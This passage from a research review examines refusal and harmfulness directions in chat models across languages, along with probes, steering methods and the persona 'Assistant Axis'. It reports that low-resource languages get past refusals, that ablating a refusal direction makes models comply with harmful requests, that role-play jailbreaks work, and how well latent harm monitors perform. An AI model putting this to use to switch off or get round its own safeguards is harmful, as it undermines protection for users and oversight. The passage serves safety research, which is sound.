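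Ivanova's measurements fit this account. The silhouette score measures how well two groups of activations separate, with 1 for clearly separate groups and 0 for overlapping ones. For harmful and harmless requests, it was 0.36 in English, 0.17 in Belarusian, 0.07 in Tajik and 0.05 in Bashkir. The Bashkir refusal direction was almost perpendicular to the English one at the layer where Ivanova extracted the Bashkir direction.

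However, the score doesn't predict refusals well in general. Wang and colleagues blame weak separation for the failures outside English, but Llama's score was higher for Yoruba (0.32) than for German (0.22), even though the model complied with 83% of requests in Yoruba and 4% in German. They suggest that the harmful Yoruba activations are tightly clustered, which raises the score even though the clusters are close together. Distance along the refusal direction would be a more relevant measure.

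The procedure may also have weakened the Bashkir and Tajik directions. Before sampling, Wang and colleagues removed every harmful prompt that the model seemed unlikely to refuse, judging by the probabilities of its first response token. If the same filter kept the same share of prompts as the model refused in Ivanova's test, it removed about 88% of the Bashkir prompts and 92% of the Tajik ones. The averages for harmful prompts could then come from far fewer than the intended 128 prompts and contain more random error. Ivanova doesn't report how many prompts passed the filter.

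The surviving prompts may also be unusual. Bashkir has many Russian loanwords, so perhaps the model mainly refuses Bashkir requests that contain recognizable Russian words. The average over the surviving prompts would then partly represent those words.

The filter also relies on a set of tokens that mark a refusal. For each language, Wang and colleagues chose the opening tokens that were common in responses to harmful prompts but not to harmless ones. In English, these include the start of "Sorry". In a language where the model hardly ever refuses, the tokens chosen this way may have nothing to do with refusal, but they would still affect which prompts pass the filter and which candidate direction is selected.

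Some evidence suggests that the model represents something relevant to refusal in these languages. Ivanova found that the similarity between the Bashkir and English directions peaks in later layers than the one used for extraction, while the similarity between the Tajik and English directions peaks in earlier ones. A direction chosen from the right layer might work better, but Ivanova didn't test this.

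Finally, the translations may be worse. Ivanova checked them using knowledge of Russian, Turkish and Persian, and was least confident about Bashkir. In two of the three Bashkir examples in the paper, an English command such as "Create" is translated as a verbal noun, closer to "creating". This reads more like a heading than a request, which could make the model less likely to refuse.

### Four African languages

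Oppong, Sahil and colleagues (2026) took more care over translation in *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages*. They machine-translated harmful questions into Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili, and native speakers corrected the results. The native speakers then wrote a second version of each question that kept the harmful intent but used terms more natural to their community.

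For each language, Oppong and colleagues took the difference of means between harmful and safe prompts and compared it with the English one, r_en. Their main measure is the retained component, the share of the English direction that appears in the other language's difference, r_l:

retained component = (r_l · r_en) / (r_en · r_en)

It equals the cosine between the two differences multiplied by the ratio of their lengths. For Swahili in Llama, the cosine was 0.46 and the Swahili difference was 59% as long as the English one, which gives 27%. The table shows the retained component (%) for the literal translations at one middle layer:

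| Language | Mistral | Llama | Qwen2.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swahili | −7.4 | 27.3 | −1.1 |
| Twi | 3.7 | 5.8 | 8.6 |
| Amharic | 2.1 | −7.4 | −1.2 |
| Hausa | −0.6 | −1.6 | 1.0 |

Every figure except the one for Swahili in Llama is below 10%, mostly because the directions are close to perpendicular. Poor machine translation is unlikely to be the main cause, since native speakers had corrected the text. The culturally adapted questions gave figures within about 3 points of the literal ones, so the language mattered much more than the version of the questions.

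Oppong and colleagues also report cosines of 0.95 to 0.996 between the directions for the literal and adapted questions, which they interpret as evidence of similar meaning. Part of this similarity arises because both directions are calculated by subtracting the same average of safe prompts, so anything unusual about those prompts appears in both.

Oppong and colleagues didn't steer the models or ablate anything, so these results don't necessarily contradict the claim that refusal directions are universal. In Ivanova's experiments, the Bashkir direction was nearly perpendicular to the English one, yet adding the English direction halved compliance in Bashkir. Similarly, the English direction may be able to cause a refusal in Hausa even if harmful Hausa requests hardly activate it, which could explain the African results. *Latent Space Refusal Anchoring* supports this explanation for Hausa,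 although not necessarily in the same models.

It is also unclear how much of each request the models understood. Native speakers who read the responses found repeated text, switches to other languages and corrupted Amharic script. But Mistral wrote a fluent Swahili answer that complied with a harmful request, so it understood at least some of the requests it failed to refuse.

To check behaviour, Oppong and colleagues measured how likely the models were to produce standard refusal phrases such as Swahili *samahani* ("sorry"). The probability averaged about 1% for both versions of the questions. They take this to mean that the models fail to start a refusal in more than 98% of cases. But a model can refuse without using a listed phrase, or answer in the wrong language, so the true refusal rate is probably higher.

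### What PolyRefuse leaves uncontrolled

The more serious problem with these comparisons is that PolyRefuse's harmful and harmless English prompts come from different collections. In *False Sense of Security*, probes trained on this kind of contrast mostly learned to tell the datasets apart. Translation carries much of the difference between the collections into all 13 languages.

The filter also weakens the pairing between languages. Wang and colleagues removed prompts that the model was unlikely to refuse, then drew 128 of the rest at random for each language. If the same 256 prompts passed the filter in two languages, for example, independent samples of 128 would share only about half their prompts. The German and Thai directions can therefore come from partly different requests, even though PolyRefuse contains every request in both languages.

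Because the requests differ between languages, the transfer can't depend on using the same ones in each, which makes it slightly more impressive. But when two directions differ, the cause may be the mix of requests as well as the language. Keeping only the requests that the model refuses in both languages would be an easy check, but it isn't practical for Tajik, where few would remain. It would also select for requests whose harm is obvious in any language.

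Judging the responses is another source of error. Ivanova counts everything that isn't a refusal as compliance, so a confused Tajik answer may count as compliance even if it contains nothing harmful. For Belarusian, Ivanova also reports a stricter measure, the attack success rate. Before any intervention it was 16% and the compliance rate was 24.7%, so roughly a third of the compliant responses apparently weren't successful attacks. This share could be larger in Tajik, where the model's answers are likely to be worse.

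The opposite mistake is to count every harmless response as a refusal. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* (2026), a study of models that use tools, asked models with 3 to 14 billion parameters to summarize the goal of harmful requests. The models identified 99% of the goals in English but only 10% to 48% in four lower-resource languages. Among responses that a judge labelled not harmful, actual refusals made up 70% in English and 23% to 61% in six other languages. Many of the remaining responses were failed attempts to do the task.

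Back-translation adds to the uncertainty, because translation software can turn a broken sentence into a fluent one or lose the words that mark a refusal. This matters little for German, where the models write well and ablation raises compliance from a few per cent to around 90%, but much more for Tajik, where the corrected effect depends on about 46 responses. Native speakers could read just those responses with very little work.

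### A shared mechanism or a shared contrast

Wang and colleagues interpret their results as evidence that models encode refusal in the same way across languages. The directions may instead have in common that they capture the difference between requests from safety tests and ordinary instructions.

Their finding that the directions are nearly parallel barely helps decide between these readings. Suppose that the contrast between collections adds the same vector of length 2 in every language, and that refusal adds a vector of length 1 that is perpendicular to this shared vector and to the refusal vectors of all other languages. The cosine between two languages' directions is then 4/5 = 0.80, even though their refusal vectors have nothing in common.

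Ablating the English direction raised compliance in German to around 90%, which contradicts this extreme version. If German refusals depended on a vector found only in German, the ablation would have left that vector in place, and the model would have gone on refusing. The part of the direction that the languages share must therefore include something that refusals depend on.

A milder version is harder to rule out. For example, the direction (2, 0, 1.5) from the toy model in the first section mixes harmfulness, (2, 0, 0), with the style of a command, (0, 0, 2). Ablating this direction changes a harmful command from (2, 0, 2) to (−0.24, 0, 0.32), so no harmfulness remains. The same happens in French, where only the second number is different. But ablating it changes a harmful question from (2, 0, 0) to (0.72, 0, −0.96), which leaves 36% of the harmfulness.

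A direction with a style confound can pass the ablation test in every language if the test requests have the same style as the training requests. PolyRefuse's test requests come from collections similar to those used for training, so they can't expose this problem. Harmful requests with a different style and range of topics would be a better test.

Adding the English direction gives stronger evidence. It makes models refuse ordinary requests in English and restores refusals of harmful ones in other languages, including Bashkir and Tajik. If the direction only made a request seem more like a command, there would be no obvious reason for the model to refuse it. In the yoga example, the model also gives danger as its reason, which suggests that the direction represents something closer to harm or refusal than to style. So these models do seem to share a mechanism for refusal across languages,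 but the causal tests don't show how much of the extracted direction belongs to it.

They also can't show that two languages use the same direction. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* found that its directions for different kinds of refusal pointed different ways, but adding any of them had nearly the same effect, increasing refusals with a similar trade-off in unnecessary ones. The German and Thai directions could likewise both activate one refusal mechanism while differing in everything else.

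*Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* (2026) takes its direction from a better-matched contrast, between prompts that the model refuses and prompts that it doesn't. Both groups come from one collection, BeaverTails, which removes the difference between collections, although the refused prompts may still concern different topics or more serious harm. Translating both groups and repeating Wang and colleagues' transfer tests would show whether the apparent universality depends on Alpaca. A direction computed from the difference between two harmless collections would be another useful control. If this direction were also nearly parallel across languages but had no effect on refusals, the high cosines in PolyRefuse would be poor evidence of a shared representation of refusal.

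## Telling recognized harm apart from refusal

When a chat model answers a harmful request in Swahili, it may have failed to recognize the harm, or it may have recognized the harm without refusing. The answer can look the same either way, but in the first case the model needs to understand Swahili better, while in the second it may only need a stronger link between recognition and refusal. The same question arose for factual truth, where probes did better than the models' own answers.

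Translation can't separate harm from refusal as long as the model refuses harmful requests in every language involved. A model that refuses a request in English usually refuses the German version too, so a difference of means contains both properties, and adding French and Spanish doesn't help. Low-resource languages supply a combination that is rare in English:

| | Refused | Answered |
|---|---|---|
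| Harmful | Most harmful requests in English | Many harmful requests in Amharic or Swahili |
| Harmless | A few requests that only sound dangerous | Most ordinary requests |

If the model answers both harmful and harmless requests in Amharic but its activations still distinguish them, actual refusals can't explain the difference. But Amharic is also harder for the model to understand, so switching to it may weaken recognition of harm as well as refusal.

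### Two positions in the prompt

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, found a way to separate recognized harm from refusal without changing the language. A chat model's template adds a few tokens after the user's instruction, such as a marker that ends the user's turn. Zhao and colleagues removed these tokens and found that models refused far fewer harmful instructions, which suggested that refusal forms at those tokens. They therefore compared activations at the last token of the instruction with those at the last token of the whole prompt.

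At each position, they found the centre of the activations for harmful instructions that the model refused and the centre for harmless instructions that it accepted. They then checked which centre was closer to the exceptions, which were harmful instructions that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. At the last instruction token, the accepted harmful instructions were closer to the refused harmful ones. At the last prompt token, they were closer to the accepted harmless ones. The refused harmless instructions showed the reverse pattern. So the activations seem to group by harmfulness at the last instruction token and by refusal at the last prompt token.

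The difference between the centres gives a harmfulness direction at the first position and a refusal direction at the second. Zhao and colleagues found that the cosine similarity between these directions was only about 0.1 in Llama 2. Adding either direction makes a model refuse harmless requests, so refusals alone can't show that the two directions represent different things.

To distinguish recognized harm from refusal, Zhao and colleagues followed each instruction with the question "Could this user prompt cause harm?" and asked the model to answer "Certainly" or "No". A model that recognizes harm should answer "Certainly", while a tendency to refuse favours "No". For a request about baking a cake, adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer from "No" to "Certainly", but adding the refusal direction left it at "No". For a request about making a bomb, adding the refusal direction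 changed the answer from "Certainly" to "No". This second case is more informative because a direction that represented harm should not have changed the answer to "No".

A reader of the authors' LessWrong post, *LLMs encode harmfulness and refusal separately*, objected that answering "No" is different from declining to answer. The authors agreed that their refusal direction may act in a shallow way, by making words that express refusal more likely. The objection doesn't weaken the evidence for a separate harmfulness direction, but it makes it less clear what the refusal direction represents.

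Zhao and colleagues also built a detector called Latent Guard, which classifies an instruction by the group its activation falls into. On harmful requests reworded to be persuasive, it was 75% accurate in Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a model trained to detect unsafe text. *Faithful Latent Harm Monitors Work No Better Than the Models Own Behaviour* (2026) reports less favourable results from comparing Latent Guard with the models' own refusals at the same false-alarm rate. At the last instruction token, Latent Guard caught about 23% of harmful cases, 10 percentage points fewer than the refusals. At the last prompt token, which Zhao and colleagues associate with refusal, it caught about 44%, 7 points more than the refusals. Harm and refusal may therefore be less cleanly divided between the two positions than the original experiments suggest.

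### Refusal and separation in 23 languages

*Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) uses the languages in which refusal fails. It extends PolyRefuse to 23 languages and groups them by their share of Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. The ten high-resource languages each have more than 1%, the seven medium-resource languages each have 0.1% to 1%, and the six low-resource languages (Swahili, Amharic, Burmese, Khmer, Sinhala and Yoruba) each have less than 0.1%.

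GPT-4o mini judged whether three chat models refused each request. The table shows average refusal rates (%):

| Model | Harmful, high-resource | Harmful, medium-resource | Harmful, low-resource | Harmless, low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 85.6 | 74.4 | 28.8 | 13.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 94.5 | 92.5 | 70.3 | 10.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 83.5 | 69.8 | 32.5 | 5.9 |
| Average | 87.9 | 78.9 | 43.9 | 9.8 |

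In an extreme case, Qwen refused 4.4% of harmful requests in Amharic and 5.4% of harmless ones, so its refusals were no use for telling the two apart.

Aziz and colleagues then computed a direction by subtracting the mean activation on harmless prompts from the mean on harmful ones, pooling prompts from the ten high-resource languages. They used the layer at which ablating this direction reduced refusals most. A prompt's harmfulness score is the dot product of its activation with the direction. They measured how well the scores separate the two groups using the AUC (or AUROC), the chance that a random harmful prompt scores higher than a random harmless one.

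Most languages had an AUC above 0.85, and even the weakest results in low-resource languages were far above chance. The few refusals can't explain these results. If the scores were no better than guessing for the harmful Amharic prompts that Qwen answered, perfect scores for the 4.4% that it refused would raise the AUC only to about 0.52. So harmful prompts are distinguishable in the activations even when the model answers them.

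### Lower scores and a new threshold

The scores of harmful prompts were lower on average in low-resource languages than in high-resource ones. The AUC can't reveal such a shift because it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose, for example, that a model refuses requests with scores above 6:

| | Harmful requests | Harmless requests | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 8, 9, 10 | 1, 2, 3 | 3 of 3 |
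| Khmer | 4, 5, 7 | 0, 1, 2 | 1 of 3 |

The AUC is 1 in both languages, but the model answers two of the three harmful Khmer requests. A threshold of 3 would separate the Khmer requests perfectly.

Aziz and colleagues tested this idea with a classifier outside the model. They kept the direction from high-resource languages and chose a new threshold for each low-resource language from a few labelled examples. One or two harmful examples and the same number of harmless ones often improved the classification. With so few examples, changing only the threshold usually worked better than computing a new direction from the low-resource language, which fits Ivanova's finding that such languages are poor sources of refusal directions.

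They also used a classifier to steer the models. It combines ten directions from high-resource languages, and in the main version its training data also include 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from the target language. If it labels a prompt harmful, the method adds the original harmfulness direction to the activations. If it labels the prompt harmless, the method ablates that direction. They measured success by selectivity, the refusal rate for harmful prompts minus the rate for harmless ones, in percentage points:

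| Model | No steering | High-resource examples only | With examples from the target language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 7B | 15.3 | 38.6 | 42.4 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 60.1 | 75.6 | 79.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 26.6 | 19.0 | 41.5 |
| Average | 34.0 | 44.4 | 54.5 |

Two earlier steering methods, CAST and AdaSteer, scored 33.6 and 6.8 with the same training examples. Both are weak baselines, since CAST did no better than no steering and AdaSteer made the models refuse more than half of the harmless prompts. The 20.5-point improvement over no steering is the more useful figure.

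The shifted threshold also doesn't explain the whole improvement. In Qwen and Gemma, most of the gain came without any examples from the target language, and these examples added only about 4 points. They were essential only in Llama, and even there they may have changed how the classifier weighs its ten directions as well as its threshold.

### Requests that the model still answers

Some harmful requests still got an answer after steering. In Gemma, the classifier had labelled 94% of these harmless, so a better classifier might help. In Qwen, it had correctly labelled 68% of them harmful, but adding the direction had not produced a refusal. Amharic was again the extreme case. The classifier detected 84% of harmful prompts, but more than half of all harmful prompts were correctly detected and steered without producing a refusal. Llama's remaining failures were split about evenly between missed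 detection and ineffective steering.

If the only problem were a score below the threshold, adding enough of the direction should fix it. The strength may have been wrong for Qwen in some languages, or the model may be unable to write a refusal in Amharic. The results also depend on the judge's instructions, which are to count garbled or irrelevant text as an answer unless it clearly refuses. People who checked 600 responses agreed with the judge on 92.5% of them. In most of the disagreements, the judge reported a refusal and the human reader did not, so the true refusal rates may be somewhat lower.

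Some answers may also be failed attempts at the task, as may have happened in Tajik. In *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, the smaller models' average rate of harmful answers fell from 64% in English to 53% in four lower-resource languages, while failed answers increased and refusals did not. Counting failed answers as failures to act on recognized harm would be misleading.

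### What the "harmfulness" direction represents

Aziz and colleagues call their direction a harmfulness direction and Wang and colleagues call theirs a refusal direction, but both compare the same collections of harmful requests with Alpaca instructions. The main difference is that Wang and colleagues filter out harmful prompts that the model seems unlikely to refuse. This filter probably changes little in high-resource languages, because the models already refuse about 88% of harmful prompts.

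The other choices Aziz and colleagues make also suit a refusal direction. They pick the layer where ablation most reduces refusals, and they take activations from the last token of the prompt, which Zhao and colleagues associate with refusal. We can therefore infer little from the direction's name about what it represents.

A small example shows why this matters. Suppose the first number in an activation represents recognized harm and the second represents a tendency to refuse. A harmful English request has the activation (2, 2) and a harmless one has (0, 0), so the difference of means points along (2, 2). Two quite different failures then produce the same score:

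| Harmful request | Activation | Score along the direction |
|---|---|---|
| English | (2, 2) | 2.8 |
| Harm fully recognized, no tendency to refuse | (2, 0) | 1.4 |
| Harm half recognized, weak tendency to refuse | (1, 1) | 1.4 |

In both failures, the score drops by half but stays above the score for a harmless request, as in Aziz and colleagues' results. Telling the two failures apart would require a direction that represents only recognized harm.

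A sensible first attempt would be to compute the direction at the last instruction token. Zhao and colleagues' findings suggest that this direction should still separate harmful from harmless Swahili requests if the model recognizes the harm but doesn't act on it. If the model only weakly recognizes the harm, the separation should shrink at this position too.

The opposite contrast holds harm constant and varies refusal. Wang and colleagues took the average activation on harmful prompts that the model answered and subtracted the average on harmful prompts that it refused. Adding this vector to the activations on refused prompts made the model answer 20% to 70% of them, and subtracting it from the activations on answered prompts restored nearly all the refusals. Both sets of prompts are harmful, so the vector should mostly represent refusal. But the answered prompts may also be less obviously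 harmful, in which case the vector would partly represent how strongly the model recognized the harm.

### Weak separation or failed action

Wang and colleagues attribute failures outside English to weak separation between harmful and harmless prompts. Aziz and colleagues argue that the separation is often good enough but the model fails to act on it. These accounts conflict less than they seem to, partly because the papers measure separation differently. Wang and colleagues' silhouette score falls as the two groups move closer together relative to their spread, whereas Aziz and colleagues' AUC stays high until the groups overlap substantially.

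For instance, if the scores in each group follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.99 means the averages are 3.3 standard deviations apart, while an AUC of 0.85 means they are 1.5 apart. The gap between harmful and harmless prompts could therefore shrink by more than half and still give an AUC that Aziz and colleagues count as good separation. A weaker representation of harm could cause the downward shift in scores.

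Wang and colleagues also acknowledge that their analysis is "downstream" of the point where a model identifies harm. They measure at the layer that best controls refusal, so weak separation there could mean that an earlier signal of harm failed to reach that layer. In that case, the weak separation would show that the model failed to act on harm it had identified.

Aziz and colleagues' results rule out the simplest version of the first account, in which the model has no information about harm in these languages. Their paper's title goes further than this evidence supports. Much of the separation could still come from style, since Aziz and colleagues use the same unmatched collections as PolyRefuse.

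Their tests on other data only partly address this problem. The best classifier for Gemma had a balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracies on harmful and harmless prompts) of 93% on MultiJail, a set of harmful prompts translated by native speakers, and 90% on IndoSafety, which includes prompts written for Indonesian culture. These tests use different harmful prompts, but the harmless ones are still Alpaca instructions, so a classifier that mainly recognizes ordinary Alpaca instructions could do well on both.

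Oppong and colleagues' results also suggest that the prompts matter. In their tests of Qwen2.5, harmful and safe Swahili prompts had almost the same average score along the English direction, which would normally mean an AUC near 0.5. Their harmful prompts came from a collection other than PolyRefuse. If Aziz and colleagues' direction partly represents the style of PolyRefuse's harmful requests, it would work well on translations of those requests and poorly on Oppong and colleagues' prompts. The studies also differ in layer and in the source of the direction, which could contribute to the different results.

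### Harmless prompts that look harmful

Balani and Panda (2026), in *Hard Negatives Reveal What Easy Negatives Hide*, replied directly to Aziz and colleagues by changing the prompts. Their easy test compares harmful requests from AdvBench, one of PolyRefuse's sources, with Alpaca instructions. Their hard test uses XSTest, a set of safe prompts written to resemble unsafe ones, together with unsafe counterparts. (The paper describes its 200 harmful prompts as safe in one place, but this appears to be a slip, since XSTest contains 200 unsafe prompts and 250 safe ones.)

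They trained a probe on English activations for each test and applied it to machine translations in nine languages. The table shows the AUC for some of them:

| Language | Easy test, Qwen2.5 7B | Hard test, Qwen2.5 7B | Hard test, Aya Expanse 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.998 |
| French | 1.000 | 0.993 | 0.995 |
| Hindi | 1.000 | 0.931 | 0.980 |
| Telugu | 0.998 | 0.791 | 0.804 |
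| Swahili | 0.991 | 0.786 | 0.767 |
| Amharic | 0.977 | 0.561 | 0.547 |

The probe appears to work almost perfectly in Amharic on the easy test, but it performs near chance on the hard one. Prompt length could explain part of the difference. A classifier that used only the number of tokens had an AUC of 0.688 on the easy English prompts and 0.534 on the hard ones. Length can matter even more elsewhere. In one test in *Latent Safety Probes* (2026), a probe on Mistral beat a length baseline by only 2.5 points.

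Bad translation doesn't seem to explain the whole drop. Balani and Panda translated the prompts back into English and compared the results with the originals. Telugu and Vietnamese had similar overlap scores, yet the AUC fell by 0.208 in Telugu and only 0.019 in Vietnamese. But these scores cover the whole sentence, and the harm in an XSTest prompt may depend on one word, so a translation could lose that word and still score well.

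The number of tokens per word is another possible cause. It correlated with the drop in both models, and after Balani and Panda controlled for it, the effect of resource level was no longer statistically significant. With only nine languages, they can't separate the two effects. Tokenization isn't the whole explanation, since Qwen splits Hindi about as finely as Amharic, but the AUC for Hindi fell by only 0.069.

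The two tests also use different layers. In Qwen, the easy probe uses layer 13 of 28 and the hard probe uses layer 23, because those layers worked best in English. If activations become more specific to each language near the output, as the word-translation experiments suggest, a probe from a late layer will transfer less well whatever the prompts are. Running both probes at both layers would show how much of the drop comes from the difference in layers.

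Balani and Panda say their probe targets harmfulness, but they take activations from the last token of the prompt, as Aziz and colleagues do. The hard test therefore shows that the easy one overstates the separation at this position, but not that the model fails to recognize harm at the last instruction token.

### Matching the topic and the form of a request

Matching prompts more closely weakens the usual direction even in English. In *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) built 450 pairs, each with a harmful and a harmless request on the same topic and in a similar form. One request might ask for help deploying malware, and the other for help analysing it during an authorized investigation.

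Schwarz computed directions from AdvBench and Alpaca in five models, then tested them on 70 of these pairs. The AUC was 0.996 to 0.999 when the harmful requests came from AdvBench and the harmless ones from XSTest, but only 0.70 to 0.86 on the matched pairs. For classifiers that used only words or short character sequences, it fell from about 0.98 to about 0.55. Those classifiers had therefore mostly learned features specific to the collections, while the activations retained some information about which request was harmful.

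The thresholds transferred even less well. They caught at least 94% of the harmful requests in the pairs but also flagged 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. A direction can thus rank requests fairly well and still fail to separate harmful requests from harmless ones about dangerous subjects. Recalibration carries the same risk, since a threshold chosen with Alpaca prompts may block legitimate questions about drugs or weapons.

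Schwarz's first result also complicates Balani and Panda's. Safe XSTest prompts were easy to separate from AdvBench requests, so they aren't difficult in themselves. The hard test is presumably difficult because it also replaces the harmful prompts.

Training on matched pairs raised the AUC to 0.980–0.995 in the three models Schwarz tested this way, so the activations do contain the distinction. But a classifier trained on the words of the same pairs reached 0.955. Even closely matched requests differ in some words, and a probe can learn those words instead of the harm.

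Combining matched pairs with translation would address both problems. Matching gives the harmful and harmless requests the same topic, structure and length, so a probe can't use those features to tell them apart in any language. Translation removes the English words, so a probe trained on English pairs has to use something the languages share if it is to work on the translations. *Minionese* (Ifebi, Kong and Mehrotra, 2026) used translated prompts matched in structure and length, and found near-chance separation in some of the lowest-resource languages and a mixture of weak recognition and weak refusal elsewhere.

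One could measure recognition without refusal by keeping only the pairs in which the model answers both requests and taking activations at the last instruction token. Good separation between harmful and harmless requests in Swahili would be fairly strong evidence that the model recognizes harm it doesn't refuse. Poor separation would be harder to interpret, because keeping only answered requests favours those whose harm is hard to see. It would help to compare them with harmful English requests that the model also answers, but these are rare. Native speakers would also have to check that each Swahili pair still contains one harmful and one harmless request.

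## The assistant persona in 31 languages

Refusal directions describe how a chat model responds to particular requests. Researchers have also looked for a direction that represents the helpful assistant, the character a chat model plays by default. Translation is harder to use as a control here because a persona shows in what the model writes, and the model may answer a question and its translation differently.

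### From role-playing to the default assistant

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, had three chat models play 275 roles, from consultant and teacher to ghost and oracle. In each role, the models answered 240 questions, such as "How do you view people who take credit for others' work?", under five different role instructions. Another model picked out the answers that stayed fully in the role, without any mention of being an AI. For each role, Lu and colleagues averaged the activations over all the tokens of these answers to get a role vector. They did the same for the models' ordinary answers to the same questions and took the difference:

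Assistant Axis = mean of default answers − mean of role vectors

This axis was also close to the main dimension along which the role vectors differed, with a cosine above 0.71 at the middle layer of each model.

Steering away from the assistant end made the models more likely to take on another identity. When asked where it came from while playing an economist, Qwen3 32B normally said it was a language model developed by Alibaba. After steering, it said it was from São Paulo. Steering towards the assistant end reduced harmful answers to role-play jailbreaks.

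Lu and colleagues also proposed a gentler intervention called activation capping. It changes an activation h only if its projection on the axis v (scaled to length one) is below a threshold τ, and then raises the projection to τ:

h → h + max(τ − h·v, 0)v

In Qwen and Llama 3.3 70B, capping several layers at once reduced harmful answers to these jailbreaks by nearly 60% without lowering overall performance on four tests of ability.

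### One axis per language

All of this was in English. In *The Assistant Persona Differs Across Languages in Activation Space*, Yoo, Rozen and Harris (2026) extracted the axis from Qwen3 32B separately in each of 31 languages. They used 30 of the roles and 50 of the questions, which GPT-5.6 Sol translated into the other 30 languages. The smaller sample hardly matters in English, where their axis had a cosine of 0.964 with the published one.

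The cosine with the English axis ranged from 0.378 for Swahili to 0.911 for Spanish, with a mean of 0.743. It averaged 0.846 in high-resource languages, 0.777 in medium-resource ones and 0.577 in low-resource ones. The rank correlation between the cosine and a language's share of web pages was 0.774 (1 would be perfect agreement). The axis was longer in high-resource languages (rank correlation 0.904), so default and role-played answers were further apart in those languages. The correlation for cosine was similar in Gemma 2 27B (0.834) and weaker in Llama 3.3 70B (0.482).

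These cosines seem low compared with those between the nearly parallel refusal directions that Wang and colleagues found. One possible reason is that the refusal directions come from activations on prompts that are translations of each other, while the Assistant Axis comes from answers that Qwen wrote separately in each language.

Other directions have shown similar ranges, however. In *PRISM* (2026), which studies how models use tools, the cosine between the English and Hindi directions was 0.41 to 0.82, depending on the model, and the Portuguese and Spanish directions were the most similar, at 0.83 to 0.95. *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation* also found that differences between simple words, such as man and woman, are more consistent in high-resource languages. So the trend with resource level may apply to many concepts, and it would be useful to measure it in Qwen for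 a direction unrelated to personas.

### How much of the gap is noise

Two estimates of the same direction rarely match perfectly, because each comes from a limited number of examples. *Misaligned Clinical Risk Classification and Cost Asymmetry in Open-Weight Large Language Models* (2026) therefore splits its patients into two halves, estimates a direction from each, and uses the cosine between the two as a ceiling for comparisons with other directions. Yoo and colleagues instead repeated the whole extraction and found a cosine of 0.969 between the two English axes and 0.886 between the two Swahili axes.

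These figures make it possible to correct for noise. Suppose each estimate is the true direction plus random noise perpendicular to everything else. If two Swahili estimates have a cosine of 0.886 with each other, each has a cosine of √0.886 with the true Swahili direction. The same holds for English with √0.969. The observed cosine between the languages is then the true cosine multiplied by both of these factors, so the true cosine is

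0.378 / √(0.969 × 0.886) = 0.378 / 0.927 ≈ 0.41

*Quantifying task-relevant representational similarity using decision variable correlation* (2025) uses the same kind of correction to compare the decisions of different observers.

The English and Swahili directions have an observed cosine of 0.378, but we would expect about 0.93 if they were identical. The gap is much too large to be noise, which could lower the cosine to 0.378 only if two Swahili extractions had a cosine of about 0.15 with each other. Yoo and colleagues report repeat extractions only for English and Swahili, but if Spanish is as repeatable as English, its cosine with English would be 0.94 after correcting for noise.

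A repeat can't reveal errors that affect both runs in the same way. If both Swahili runs used the same prompts, a mistranslated role would distort both axes and could make them agree better. *Steering Follows Geometry, Not Labels* (2026) found a similar problem in a speech model, where roughly a third of the apparent similarity between two emotion directions was due to using recordings of the same ten speakers for both. A stricter repeat for Swahili would use different roles and questions and a new translation.

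Some of the gap could also come from rewording. Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, computed steering vectors for the same behaviours from seven types of prompt, all in English, and found that the vectors pointed in noticeably different directions. Computing a second English axis from paraphrased roles and questions would show how much of the difference between the English and Swahili axes could come from rewording alone.

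### Role-play, translation and tokens

Qwen stayed fully in role in 82% of its answers in high-resource languages, 68% in medium-resource languages and 38% in low-resource ones. Only answers fully in role count towards the axis, so the low-resource axes came from about half as many role vectors.

To check whether the trend arises because low-resource languages have fewer usable answers, Yoo and colleagues recomputed every axis from all the answers, including those that didn't stay in the role. The rank correlation between cosine and web share was still 0.774, and the correlation between the axis's length and web share changed only from 0.904 to 0.908, so the smaller number of usable answers doesn't explain the trend.

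But answers that fail to take on a role shorten the unfiltered axes if those answers resemble default ones. In that case, an axis with 38% of answers in the role would be less than half as long as one with 82%, even if successful role-playing were identical in both languages. This could produce a trend in length, but it wouldn't by itself change the direction. The filtered axes have the opposite weakness, since they include only what Qwen manages to play in each language. Both versions give the same correlation for direction, so the filter is unlikely to be the cause of that correlation.

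The translations are harder to rule out as a cause, because no native speaker checked them. An error in a question may partly cancel in the subtraction, since it affects both the default and role-played answers, but an error in a role affects only the role-played answers. Even a correct translation can change a role. For example, the natural Swahili equivalent of "elder", one of the 30 roles, is *mzee*, which is also an everyday respectful way to address an older man.

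The language Qwen answered in also matters. When Yoo and colleagues later tested jailbreaks, an English introduction often made Qwen answer in English even if the request was in another language. They translated the whole prompt for the extraction, which should reduce this problem, but they don't report the language of the answers. If Qwen switched to English more often in its default answers than in its role-played ones, the Javanese axis would partly be a language vector.

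Tokenization may explain part of the trend in direction. Qwen splits text in low-resource languages into more tokens, and an average over many small pieces of words could contain less of the persona. Tokens per character had a rank correlation of −0.875 with the cosine, stronger than the 0.774 for web share. When Yoo and colleagues put both into a regression, each still mattered, with coefficients of −0.429 for tokens and 0.485 for web share. For the length of the axis, only web share mattered. In a separate regression, the similarity of a language's basic vocabulary to English made no significant difference after accounting for web share.

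These regressions adjust for differences between languages one at a time, but they can't make the answers comparable. Swahili answers may be shorter, simpler or about different things. A more direct control would be to translate the English answers into Swahili and run Qwen on the translations instead of having it write its own answers. Any remaining difference between English and Swahili would then have to come from the translation or from how Qwen represents the text. Lu and colleagues used a similar control to compare two versions of Gemma. They ran the base model on answers that the chat model had written, and found nearly the same main persona dimensions.

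### A second way to extract the persona

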